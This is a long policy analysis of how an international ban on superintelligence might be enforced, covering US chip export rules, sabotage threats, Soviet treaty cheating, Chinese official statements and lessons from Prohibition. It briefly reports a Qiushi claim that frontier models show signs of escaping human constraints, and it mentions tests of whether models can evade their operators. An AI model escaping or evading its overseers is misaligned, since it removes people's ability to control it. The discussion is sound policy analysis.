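A treaty between the United States and China would not bind other countries. Scher and colleagues think that without worldwide enforcement, the next closest developer would catch up within a couple of years. They expect almost every country to join once the two largest powers have, partly for security and for access to AI computing that the treaty permits. If a country refuses, they propose that members start with export controls on AI chips and the machines that make them, then add diplomacy, visa bans and economic sanctions. If the country still continued, members could try to disrupt its project.

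Leahy and Alfour suggest using pressure more widely, with export controls against countries that build data centres above a certain size and tariffs or embargoes against those that automate too much of their economy. These penalties would apply to conduct short of building a superintelligence, and a country could reasonably see them as an attempt to keep it poor. Such a broad rule would probably lead more countries to refuse to sign than a narrower one would.

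In the game, penalties can deter a government that has little fear of superintelligence. A government that puts the risk at 2 per cent expects to gain 7.8 by building alone, so it will hold back if it expects to lose more than that through sanctions or sabotage. But its rivals must be willing to impose the penalty, and sanctions hurt both sides. Governments that take the danger seriously will accept that harm more readily than those that joined to please an ally.

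Supply controls should work well against most possible holdouts, because a mid-sized country that refused to sign would have to build a data centre without buying from the few companies that supply advanced chips. China is the exception, as it has its own chip industry and a large stock of American hardware. If China refused to sign, the pressure would have to come from something like the controls the United States already uses against it.

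### The American chip rule of November 2026

The latest of these controls took effect on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips without importing them, by training models in other countries' data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, wanted to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing limits (BIS, 2026). Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the rule's more specific aim of undermining Chinese and other embargoed companies' ability to train advanced "SI models". SI stands for "super intelligence", but the rule uses it for AI in general.

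Under the rule, a seller anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that operate as a single facility count as one. The rule also covers chips that change use after the sale, and it requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a risk of diversion. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have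 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

The rule has been in operation for only two weeks, too short a time to judge its results, but Chinese companies seem to expect it to hurt them. Moonshot thinks the interval between its major models could grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Suppose each Moonshot model were two months behind the Americans at launch and no other Chinese company did better. Just before each new launch, China would be about eight months behind on the old schedule and 14 on the new one. That would be a considerable delay, but it would not stop a determined government from eventually reaching superintelligence.

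Chinese companies also have ways to adapt. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that the spread of distillation could undercut the chip controls, because it lets developers build on their American rivals' models. American companies have responded with better safeguards, which The Business Times says partly explain why Z.AI, another Chinese company, missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters. But on 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has a quarter as many parameters, and said that a new design let it match models of 2 to 3 trillion. If the claim is right, a shortage of chips is pushing Chinese researchers to make efficiency gains that weaken any limit on compute.

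The rule has two obvious weaknesses as a model for enforcing a ban. First, it leaves a lot of computing power unregulated. A cluster just below the limit could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the most the MIRI treaty would allow anyone, in about a month, and a company could apparently rent several such clusters as long as they were not linked. Second, the licence requirement depends on what the seller knows, so sellers have a reason not to ask many questions, although they are supposed to investigate their customers under the rule.

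The second weakness is political, since US policy on chip exports has changed repeatedly. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips in January 2025, and in May the Trump administration said that it would not enforce it. Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries may have used the resulting confusion to buy advanced chips without licences, according to Quartz (2026), though officials say licences had been required since 2023. In January 2026 the government loosened its policy on selling China chips such as Nvidia's H200, replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Ten months later it tightened the rules on overseas data centres. A ban meant to last for decades would need much steadier enforcement. A treaty might help, since a change of policy in Washington would then break a promise to other governments,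 but presidents have withdrawn from treaties before.

### Sabotage and the risk of war

If trade pressure failed, members would have to decide whether to stop a project by force. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that this could mean military strikes, and even war if the other country escalated. It asks governments to say so clearly in advance, so that nobody starts a project believing the others are bluffing. It cites the limited American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent.

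Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, but a strike on a data centre in China, Russia or the United States would be an attack on a nuclear power, and no government has experience of doing that safely. North Korea, which the same page mentions as a country that built nuclear weapons but has not used them, is a poor example for advocates because, if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, just building a superintelligence would be a disaster.

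In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage could restrain countries without any ban. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would disable the project. They could begin with spying and covert tampering, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and bomb the buildings as a last resort. Expecting this, governments would not try.

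The proposal's advantage over a treaty is that it can deter a country that doesn't believe superintelligence is dangerous, as long as that country believes its rivals would act. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang were sceptical of a moratorium because armies want many of the abilities it would forbid, and because each side would suspect the other of secret work. Governments could also combine the two approaches, with a treaty to define the forbidden projects and sabotage as the punishment.

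Nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone would know that an attack had happened. Progress towards superintelligence is harder to detect, because it is gradual and a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one serving customers. A government that waited for proof might act too late, but if it acted on suspicion it might destroy a lawful business and start a war. Sabotage may also achieve little if the developers have copied their model elsewhere. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest reducing the danger by agreeing beforehand on which actions would bring which response, and by building data centres away from cities. These precautions are sensible, but agreeing on them takes some of the trust that a treaty needs.

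I think the threat of force is credible against a weak country that most of the world opposes, but much less credible between the United States and China. A ban between those two would have to depend mainly on both governments wanting to keep it.

### Signing without complying

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the clearest warning against relying on signatures. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons, and it was one of the three governments responsible for looking after the treaty. Over the next two years it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that became a centre of its secret weapons work. The whole programme grew to employ tens of thousands of people. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas tell its history in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012).

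The programme continued after a fatal accident in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States voiced suspicions the following year but could not prove them, and outside scientists confirmed the cause only in the 1990s. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the work from the inside. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. The Soviet Union had cheated for about 17 years, the whole time the convention had been in force.

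Advocates can fairly answer that the convention had no inspectors, whereas the MIRI draft is largely about inspection. A secret AI project would also need thousands of chips, which foreign governments could try to count, while a biological weapons laboratory uses much the same equipment as a vaccine factory. An insider, Pasechnik, exposed the Soviet programme, which supports the drafters' emphasis on whistleblowers. But he came forward 14 years after the convention took effect, and a hidden AI project might need much less time.

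The convention let a country take its suspicions to the United Nations Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. The MIRI draft repeats this flaw in its rules on challenge inspections.

The Soviet case also supports the game's lesson about assurance. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the Americans were running a secret programme too. He changed his mind after visiting American sites in 1991 and finding no sign of one. A visit 15 years earlier would have removed one reason for the Soviet programme, though it might not have ended it.

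The United States did not restart its biological weapons programme when it suspected the Soviet Union of cheating. It had given up these weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, because it saw little military use for them and had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A government that suspected a rival of secretly building a superintelligence would have no such substitute. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building a superintelligence themselves. In the game, a leader who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent should abandon the agreement once the chance that the rival is complying falls below 40 per cent, so suspicion alone could end a treaty that both sides were keeping.

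## What China's leadership has said and done about limits on advanced AI

If suspicion alone is enough to end a treaty, the treaty depends heavily on what each side believes about the other. Many American critics of a ban believe China would not comply. They may mean that China's leaders do not take loss of control seriously, that they would not slow their own companies even if they did, or that they would never let foreign inspectors in. Chinese leaders have spoken often about keeping AI under human control, much less often about slowing its development, and very little about inspection.

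### Whose statements carry weight

Xi Jinping leads the Communist Party, the state and the armed forces, and other officials repeat his positions. His speeches are the most authoritative, followed by those of his colleagues on the Politburo Standing Committee, the seven men at the top of the party. Laws and ministry rules show what the state requires of companies. The party's journals and newspapers print both official positions and essays by individual writers, and outsiders often cannot tell them apart. Scientists who advise the government speak more freely, and company leaders speak partly to investors.

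*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that the ideas of scientists and other intellectuals help shape Chinese policy, and that companies work under state pressure but are not wholly run by the state. However, officials rather than scientists would negotiate a treaty.

A leader gives up nothing by telling foreign guests at a conference that AI must stay under human control. Ordering a Chinese company to delay a model would mean losing money and prestige, so one such order would be better evidence of support for limits than several speeches.

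### Fear of losing control

The most authoritative statement is Xi's speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. MIRI's memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes him as saying that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He also called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He had already asked for the last three in April 2025, at a Politburo study session where he called the risks of AI unprecedented. He was speaking then to the party's own senior officials, so the July speech was not just meant to please foreigners.

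Safety was one of the speech's four themes, alongside open innovation, cultural diversity and global governance, according to a commentary by the state news agency Xinhua, *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026). Chen Zhimin's People's Daily essay, *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径* (2026), quotes the speech at greater length. Right after the words about human control, Xi urged countries to oppose stretching the idea of national security in AI and putting one country's security above another's. He almost certainly had American chip controls in mind.

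At Davos in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and Standing Committee member, warned that "reckless competition among countries" would lead to a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that people ignore. He also argued for safety measures, but as a way to develop AI faster, saying that a driver cannot accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work.

The strongest wording appeared on 16 November 2026 in Qiushi, the theoretical journal of the party's Central Committee. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an article on the practical challenges of governing AI globally, Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, which might even threaten human survival.

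Readers disagree about how much this means. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Sheehan studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. Others may see only the journal's own opinion, with no change of policy behind it.

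The translation "intelligence explosion" is also open to doubt. The usual Chinese term is *zhineng baozha*, but the article uses *zhineng baofa*, which some Chinese readers take more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence. The rest of the sentence favours the stronger reading because it refers to AI having goals of its own, which would not result from a burst of new products.

The warning is one sentence at the end of a paragraph about deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. It was probably intentional, because on 27 November the journal's website published a shorter version, Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), with the same sentence word for word. The editors would hardly have run it again if the leadership had objected, although the leadership may tolerate the warning without adopting it as policy.

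The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had set out different priorities two months earlier. In an essay of 13 September, he put social stability first, citing deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare", and ranked cyberthreats second. He did not mention human extinction, according to Catherine Thorbecke's column in The Straits Times, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact* (2026) reports that he warned AI could be an immediate risk to the party's hold on power. Chen runs China's main intelligence agency, so his emphasis on subversion is unsurprising. He would presumably also have a say in whether foreign inspectors could enter a Chinese data centre.

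This is somewhat encouraging for advocates, because a party that fears whatever it cannot control has an obvious reason to fear superintelligence. But the government can respond to the threats on Chen's list with censorship, surveillance and better cyberdefence while Chinese companies build more powerful models.

Scientists with official positions go much further. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction, and he signed that year's open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. On a panel with Bernie Sanders in April 2026, he said that nobody has a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough. The official *People's Daily* published a dialogue with him on the subject in January 2026, Peng and Zeng's *为何全球关注超级人工智能*. He also helps lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart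 to the British and American AI safety institutes.

The claim that China's leaders ignore loss of control is therefore wrong, but we don't know how likely they think it is. In the two-country game described earlier, holding back made sense only if a government put the chance of catastrophe above about 9 per cent. Xi's phrases are as consistent with an estimate of 1 per cent as with one of 30 per cent.

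### Willingness to slow down

No official in MIRI's memo proposes that China slow its own AI development. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, came closest in 2023, when he said people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In September 2026, after a week of warnings from Silicon Valley that AI might destroy humanity, China dismissed what it saw as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times. A country that is behind in AI has some reason to be suspicious when those ahead ask everyone to slow down.

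Qing Yuan takes the danger more seriously but does not ask for a slowdown either. The article recommends leaving industry room to experiment, drawing safety "red lines" that nobody may cross, and letting each country choose how to regulate. A red line could forbid superintelligence, but Qing Yuan does not specify any.

Much of Chinese policy aims to spread AI through the economy. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. These targets are compatible with a ban, at least on paper, because factories and hospitals can use existing models, which the MIRI treaty would allow. A government that mainly wanted higher productivity would lose less from a halt than one that expected superintelligence to decide its contest with the United States. But China is still pursuing frontier AI.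 According to Chen Zhimin, the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 also calls for breakthroughs in basic AI theory and core technology, and for developing models and chips together.

Chinese companies are openly interested in recursive self-improvement, which several of the proposed bans would prohibit or restrict. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu, known abroad as Z.AI, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies have come to expect AGI but not superintelligence. An executive who expects this might see automated research as an ordinary gain in efficiency. These are company ambitions rather than state policy, and American companies are doing much the same, but Beijing would have to stop the Chinese companies to comply with a ban.

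China's government could probably enforce limits on advanced AI. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026) describes Chinese AI regulation as the most extensive and detailed in the world. Companies must register and test their models, and they face strict rules on companion chatbots and on labelling AI-generated content. Regulators can also act abruptly. In November 2020, they halted the initial public offering of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin. The offering would have been the largest in history.

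This is good evidence that Beijing has the power to slow AI, but not that it is willing to. China's early AI rules dealt mainly with online information, and Sheehan says the system as a whole did not dramatically slow innovation. Beijing has not yet shown that it would hold back its best companies because their models were becoming too capable.

Bitcoin mining is a closer comparison, because it also takes many specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Beijing clearly ordered a crackdown on it in 2021, but a large underground industry remained. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of the world's Bitcoin computing power fell from almost half in April to zero in July, but was back above a fifth by September. Some miners had probably hidden their location and never stopped. A frontier training run would be harder to conceal than mining, which can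 be done in small, scattered groups.

### Foreign inspectors

China is likely to be most reluctant about inspection. Tong Zhao, a specialist in Chinese nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, has written about Chinese distrust of arms agreements with a stronger rival. A limit agreed while the United States is ahead could make its lead permanent, and openness is riskier for the weaker side because it exposes vulnerabilities. Zhao's *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024) attributes the growth of China's nuclear arsenal largely to a belief that greater strength would make Washington accept China's rise. Leaders who thought the same way about AI would want to catch up before negotiating.

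A treaty that froze training now would leave China roughly six months behind the United States in models and further behind in chips. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Advocates can reply that a treaty would also stop the leading country, and that a country that expects to lose a race gains the most from ending it. Whether Beijing sees a treaty as a way to hold China back or a way to avoid losing probably depends on whether it thinks it can win.

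China's record on inspection is mixed. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and has since received hundreds of inspections. It lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect civilian nuclear sites, but only those it has listed, and the other recognised nuclear powers have the same arrangement. In the 1996 negotiations on the nuclear test ban, China pushed for a high barrier to on-site inspections, and the treaty requires 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council to approve one. In July 2021, China rejected a World Health Organization plan for further research into the origins of Covid-19 that included audits of laboratories in Wuhan.

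China has accepted inspectors from international bodies at sites it has declared, but has resisted challenge inspections, which are prompted by suspicion. The MIRI draft requires both. Its permanent inspectors at declared data centres would extend a practice China already accepts, although some of them would be Americans working inside China's most valuable companies. China would find challenge inspections much harder to accept, and would probably insist on the veto that the draft gives both governments. The United States has also been reluctant to accept inspections, and in 2001 it rejected a proposed inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly to protect commercial secrets.

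Unrelated disputes can also interrupt cooperation. In July 2024, China suspended nuclear arms-control talks with the United States over American weapons sales to Taiwan. If China suspended AI inspections in a similar dispute, the United States would have to decide within days or weeks whether China was protesting or preparing to break out of the agreement.

### Treaty drafts and one-party government

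Some treaty proposals rely on institutions that China does not have. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path*, an earlier plan for a 20-year halt to developing superintelligence, calls for national regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making". These regulators could stop training runs, revoke licences and, in extreme cases, dissolve companies. Critics object that no Chinese regulator is independent of the Communist Party, so if the leadership wanted a laboratory to exceed the limit, the regulator could not refuse and might help hide the violation.

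Local officials might not comply even if the leadership wanted to. Provinces and cities carry out much of Beijing's policy, and their leaders have long advanced their careers through growth and investment. During the clean-air campaign that began in 2013, officials in industrial areas such as Hebei under-reported emissions and interfered with monitoring equipment to protect local factories. Enforcement improved once Beijing sent its own inspection teams. Officials in a city that had built its economy around an AI company would have a similar reason to leave some chips off the treaty's register.

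This criticism applies less to the MIRI draft, which relies on foreign inspectors working alongside the machines rather than on an independent national regulator. But the draft also relies on interviews with researchers and on whistleblowers. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. China had also broadened its counter-espionage law in 2023 to cover any documents and data that bear on national security, so an engineer who told American inspectors about a secret project could be tried as a spy. China would have to change its law to comply with the treaty, and its researchers would have to believe that the change would protect them.

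One-party rule also has advantages for enforcement. If the leadership decided to stop a line of research, it would not need to win a vote, and the party committees inside companies and research institutes could pass on the order and report who ignored it. The same few leaders could reverse the order just as quickly. The civil nuclear industry offers a possible model for a treaty. Its Chinese regulators answer to the party-led government, but they have technical expertise and work with international inspectors. A treaty on this model would require China to let others check its compliance, but would not require an independent regulator.

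### Three Trump-Xi meetings in 2026

Trump and Xi have met three times in 2026. According to Sheehan, the United States and China agreed after the May summit in Beijing to set up a government dialogue on AI. Expectations for the next meeting were low. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) also warns in its headline against counting them out.

Xi and Trump met again in Washington in late September. Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which suggested he still opposed guardrails, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and to open a channel for serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S.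 and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what would count as an incident or what each side would have to report. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which makes them sound closer to a ban than they are, because the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, as it did in the November chip rule. The White House said that China had agreed to use the term, but Xinhua's English report of the leaders' next meeting uses "artificial intelligence". On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the new name in official documents and gave regulators 60 days to write a legal definition, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'*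 (2026). This could complicate drafting a ban, because the same word might mean all AI in one American legal text and a system that does not yet exist in another.

Just after the summit, Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He compared fears that AI could kill everyone to climate change, which he calls a hoax. Asked about working with China, he said he "would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

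Xi and Trump met for the third time on 19 November, at an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Xi said that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). They did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). The new American rule on overseas data centres took effect the same day.

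Trump sounded more cooperative a day later, saying that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", as jacquesthibs quotes him. Bessent said the two had also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither agreement appears in Xinhua's account of the meeting. The military agreement resembles Xi's November 2024 statement with President Biden that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. Both limit how AI is used, not how capable it may become, and neither government has announced a way to check the other's compliance.

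This record supports the advocates' reply that Washington is an obstacle too. Critics who say China would refuse a ban are predicting its answer to an offer no American president has made. In both September and November, Xi spoke in favour of keeping AI under control while Trump resisted rules. But while Trump refuses coordination, Xi can ask for it without being pressed to say what China would give up. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

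### MIRI's reading and Sheehan's

MIRI concludes from the Chinese statements that China has been willing to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. Besides Xi, Ding and Zhang, its memo quotes Premier Li Qiang, who in July 2025 wanted a global framework with broad consensus "as soon as possible". It also notes that China signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which about 30 governments agreed that AI risks call for international cooperation. The memo is evidence against the claim that Beijing would refuse to talk, but "governance" covers much more than a ban, including technical standards and help for poorer countries, which are prominent in Chinese proposals. The officials also mostly want to work through the United Nations, whereas the MIRI treaty would give control to a two-member council.

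Sheehan thinks that binding agreements are "probably not possible right now". He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the dangers of its own AI out of self-interest, whatever the other does. Officials and researchers would meet to exchange warnings and methods, such as ways to test whether a model can design a pathogen or evade its operators. Some of this knowledge could also help a rival build stronger models. Sheehan would share a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable. He would not loosen chip controls in exchange for safety measures, because a government that adopted such measures only as a concession would carry them out badly. He would end the talks if looser chip controls were all China wanted.

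Sheehan (2024) had already reported that safety was rising on Beijing's list of priorities, though it remained tied up with geopolitical competition and technological progress. His scepticism is therefore not based on a belief that China is indifferent to safety. He also expects the most important decisions to be made within each country, so American reluctance matters as much as Chinese reluctance.

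The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because MIRI has shown that senior Chinese officials want to talk about controlling AI, while Sheehan doubts that talks can soon produce binding limits. The meetings so far have gone much as he expected, producing a dialogue, an incident channel and a promise about military decisions. Advocates can fairly answer that he describes the politics of July 2026, which could change quickly after a serious accident. He concedes that his approach might prove insufficient and would then have to change.

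Parallel safety work could even make a ban easier to reach, because officials who discuss their tests in detail can learn whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a danger. Sheehan wants each side to gain confidence in the other's understanding, not in its good intentions, so a treaty would still need inspectors.

### What would be stronger evidence

More speeches about human control would add little to what is already known. Better evidence would come from decisions that require China to give something up, or from its response to a specific offer.

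| Claim | Evidence that would help the case for a ban | Evidence that would hurt it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders fear losing control | A party or government order to Chinese officials that says when AI development must stop | Later party texts drop the warning about human survival |
| China would slow its companies | A regulator holds back a leading model because it is too capable, or requires approval for automated research | The state funds projects that aim at recursive self-improvement |
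| China would accept inspection | Foreign experts count the chips in a Chinese data centre, in return for a similar visit in the United States | Beijing rejects a detailed offer of equal access |

A pair of trial visits would be the most informative of these. Inspectors could carry them out with existing methods at data centres that both governments already know about, and neither side would have to stop training. Critics would also learn more from a Chinese refusal than from guessing. But an American president would have to be willing to open a data centre too, and Trump has said that the side in the lead does not open up to its rivals.

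Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Their tariff truce will probably take up much of that meeting. If they also discuss AI, they could start by defining the incidents each must report to the other, since the September agreement didn't.

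## The comparison with alcohol and drug prohibition

Even if the American and Chinese governments both kept to a ban, private developers might not. An opponent of the Future of Life Institute's Statement wrote in Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) that "if ASI is outlawed, only outlaws will develop it," and expected criminals and terrorists to build black-market versions from leaked code or in underground laboratories. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose predicted that if only some Western countries adopted a pause, illegal laboratories there would rent hardware abroad to avoid detection and would presumably give much less attention to safety than legal ones.

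The slogan comes from the American argument over guns, but people usually support it with the history of alcohol and drug prohibition. That history is a good guide to AI only if four conditions also hold for AI. People must still want the banned product, somebody must be able to make it in small, hidden places, and illegal sellers must be able to profit from it. The illegal product must also be more dangerous than the legal one, as bootleg liquor was when it contained wood alcohol.

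### How much Americans drank under Prohibition

National Prohibition lasted from January 1920 to December 1933. It banned making, transporting and selling alcoholic drinks, but not drinking them. Nobody could count illegal sales, so economists estimate consumption from its effects. *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (Miron and Zwiebel, 1991) uses statistics on deaths, mental health and crime. It estimates that consumption first fell to about 30 per cent of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose over several years to 60 or 70 per cent. Consumption was about the same just after repeal.

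Sales records from before and after Prohibition suggest that it reduced drinking. According to American Heritage, Americans of drinking age drank an average of 2.60 gallons of pure alcohol a year between 1906 and 1910, 0.97 gallons in 1934, and 1.54 gallons between 1936 and 1941. *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, gives a less favourable estimate, citing the economist Clark Warburton's finding that purchases may have fallen only 20 per cent between 1911–14 and 1927–30.

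It is harder to say how much of the fall the ban caused. Deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking can cause, dropped from 14.8 per 100,000 people in 1907 to 7.1 in 1920, so most of the decline came before national Prohibition could have had much effect. Many states already had their own bans, and the government restricted brewing and distilling during the First World War to save grain. Dills and Miron (2003) estimate in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* that the national ban reduced cirrhosis by only 10 to 20 per cent. Miron (1999) had earlier concluded in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* that the ban had a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it.

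Under Prohibition, the standard example of a failed ban, alcohol consumption therefore fell sharply and then partly recovered, though there is some doubt about the cause. One possible explanation Miron gives is that bootleggers evaded the law so cheaply that prices barely rose. If so, bans, including one on superintelligence, should work better where evasion is expensive.

### The iron law of prohibition

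Critics of drug laws also argue that bans make products stronger. According to Mises Wire, Richard Cowan, a campaigner for legal cannabis, called this the "iron law of prohibition" in National Review to explain the arrival of crack cocaine. A letter from the Cato Institute summarizes the idea as "the harder the enforcement, the harder the drug."

The reasoning is that a smuggler's risk depends mostly on the size of the load. Suppose it costs $4 to smuggle a litre of any drink. A litre of beer at 5 per cent contains 50 millilitres of alcohol, so smuggling adds 8 cents per millilitre of alcohol. A litre of whisky at 40 per cent contains 400 millilitres, so smuggling adds only 1 cent per millilitre. Smugglers will therefore prefer whisky, even if their customers would rather have beer.

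The most striking recent case is fentanyl, a synthetic opioid much stronger than heroin, which it has effectively replaced in British Columbia. Toxicologists there have found fentanyl in more than 85 per cent of people killed by illegal drugs since 2018, according to *Fentanyl concentrations in unregulated opioids and the blood of drug toxicity decedents*. Britain provides a different kind of support. *Legislating novel psychoactive substances* reports that after Britain banned a wide range of new synthetic stimulants in 2016, users appear to have gone back to cocaine, and cocaine turned up in many more deaths. But by then the synthetic stimulants and cocaine were both illegal, and cocaine was becoming purer and more plentiful across Europe anyway.

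Other evidence counts against the iron law. Aziani (2026) summarises research by Jonathan Caulkins and Peter Reuter which found that cannabis became much stronger and cheaper when companies could sell it legally for profit. Midgette and Reuter (2024) found in *The Dynamics of US Drug Markets* that American overdose deaths had doubled roughly every eight years for four decades, through many changes of policy. Fentanyl looks statistically like a continuation of that trend. It is also cheaper than heroin, which would attract dealers whatever the level of policing. The iron law seems to be a real tendency in smuggling but a poor general explanation of why drugs get stronger.

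Bootleggers switched to stronger drink to make their loads smaller. The same pressure would mostly push AI developers toward weaker models, because a developer who wants a smaller site has to train a smaller model, which will usually be less capable. However, the need to hide would also reward anyone who found a way to get more out of each chip. An underground that survived for long might therefore speed up the algorithmic progress that makes hiding easier.

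### A still and a training site

The table compares two kinds of illegal producer with a site of 10,000 H100s, roughly the size at which outsiders can recognise an undisguised data centre.

| | Moonshine still | Fentanyl laboratory | Large training site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A boiler and copper tubing | Glassware and a pill press | Chips costing about $310 million, plus networking and cooling |
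| Suppliers | Any grocer | Many chemical traders | A handful of chip companies |
| Power | A fire | A household supply | About 10 megawatts |
| Staff | One or two people | A few people | Dozens of specialists or more |
| Customers | Neighbours who pay cash | Dealers | Millions of subscribers, or none if the owner keeps the model |

Most of the differences between AI and alcohol or drugs favour a ban. In *Can a technology really be stopped?* (If Anyone Builds It), Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI with uranium enrichment, which private companies cannot do without government oversight, and note that most people do not keep dozens of top AI chips in their garages. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) also thinks a ban should target the chips. The comparison with uranium makes a ban look a little easier than it would be, because legal businesses own millions of AI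 chips but few centrifuges.

*Mitigating pause failures*, by the campaign group PauseAI, predicts that private groups would need at least a decade longer than the big technology companies to gather the resources for AGI in secret. That may be too optimistic. A thousand H100s cost about $31 million, which a large drug-trafficking organisation could afford, and could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. If training a superintelligence took 10²⁷ FLOP at first and the requirement fell threefold a year, the traffickers could start a year-long training run in just under four years. They would also have to learn the methods that reduced the requirement, which would arrive more slowly if research on them were a crime.

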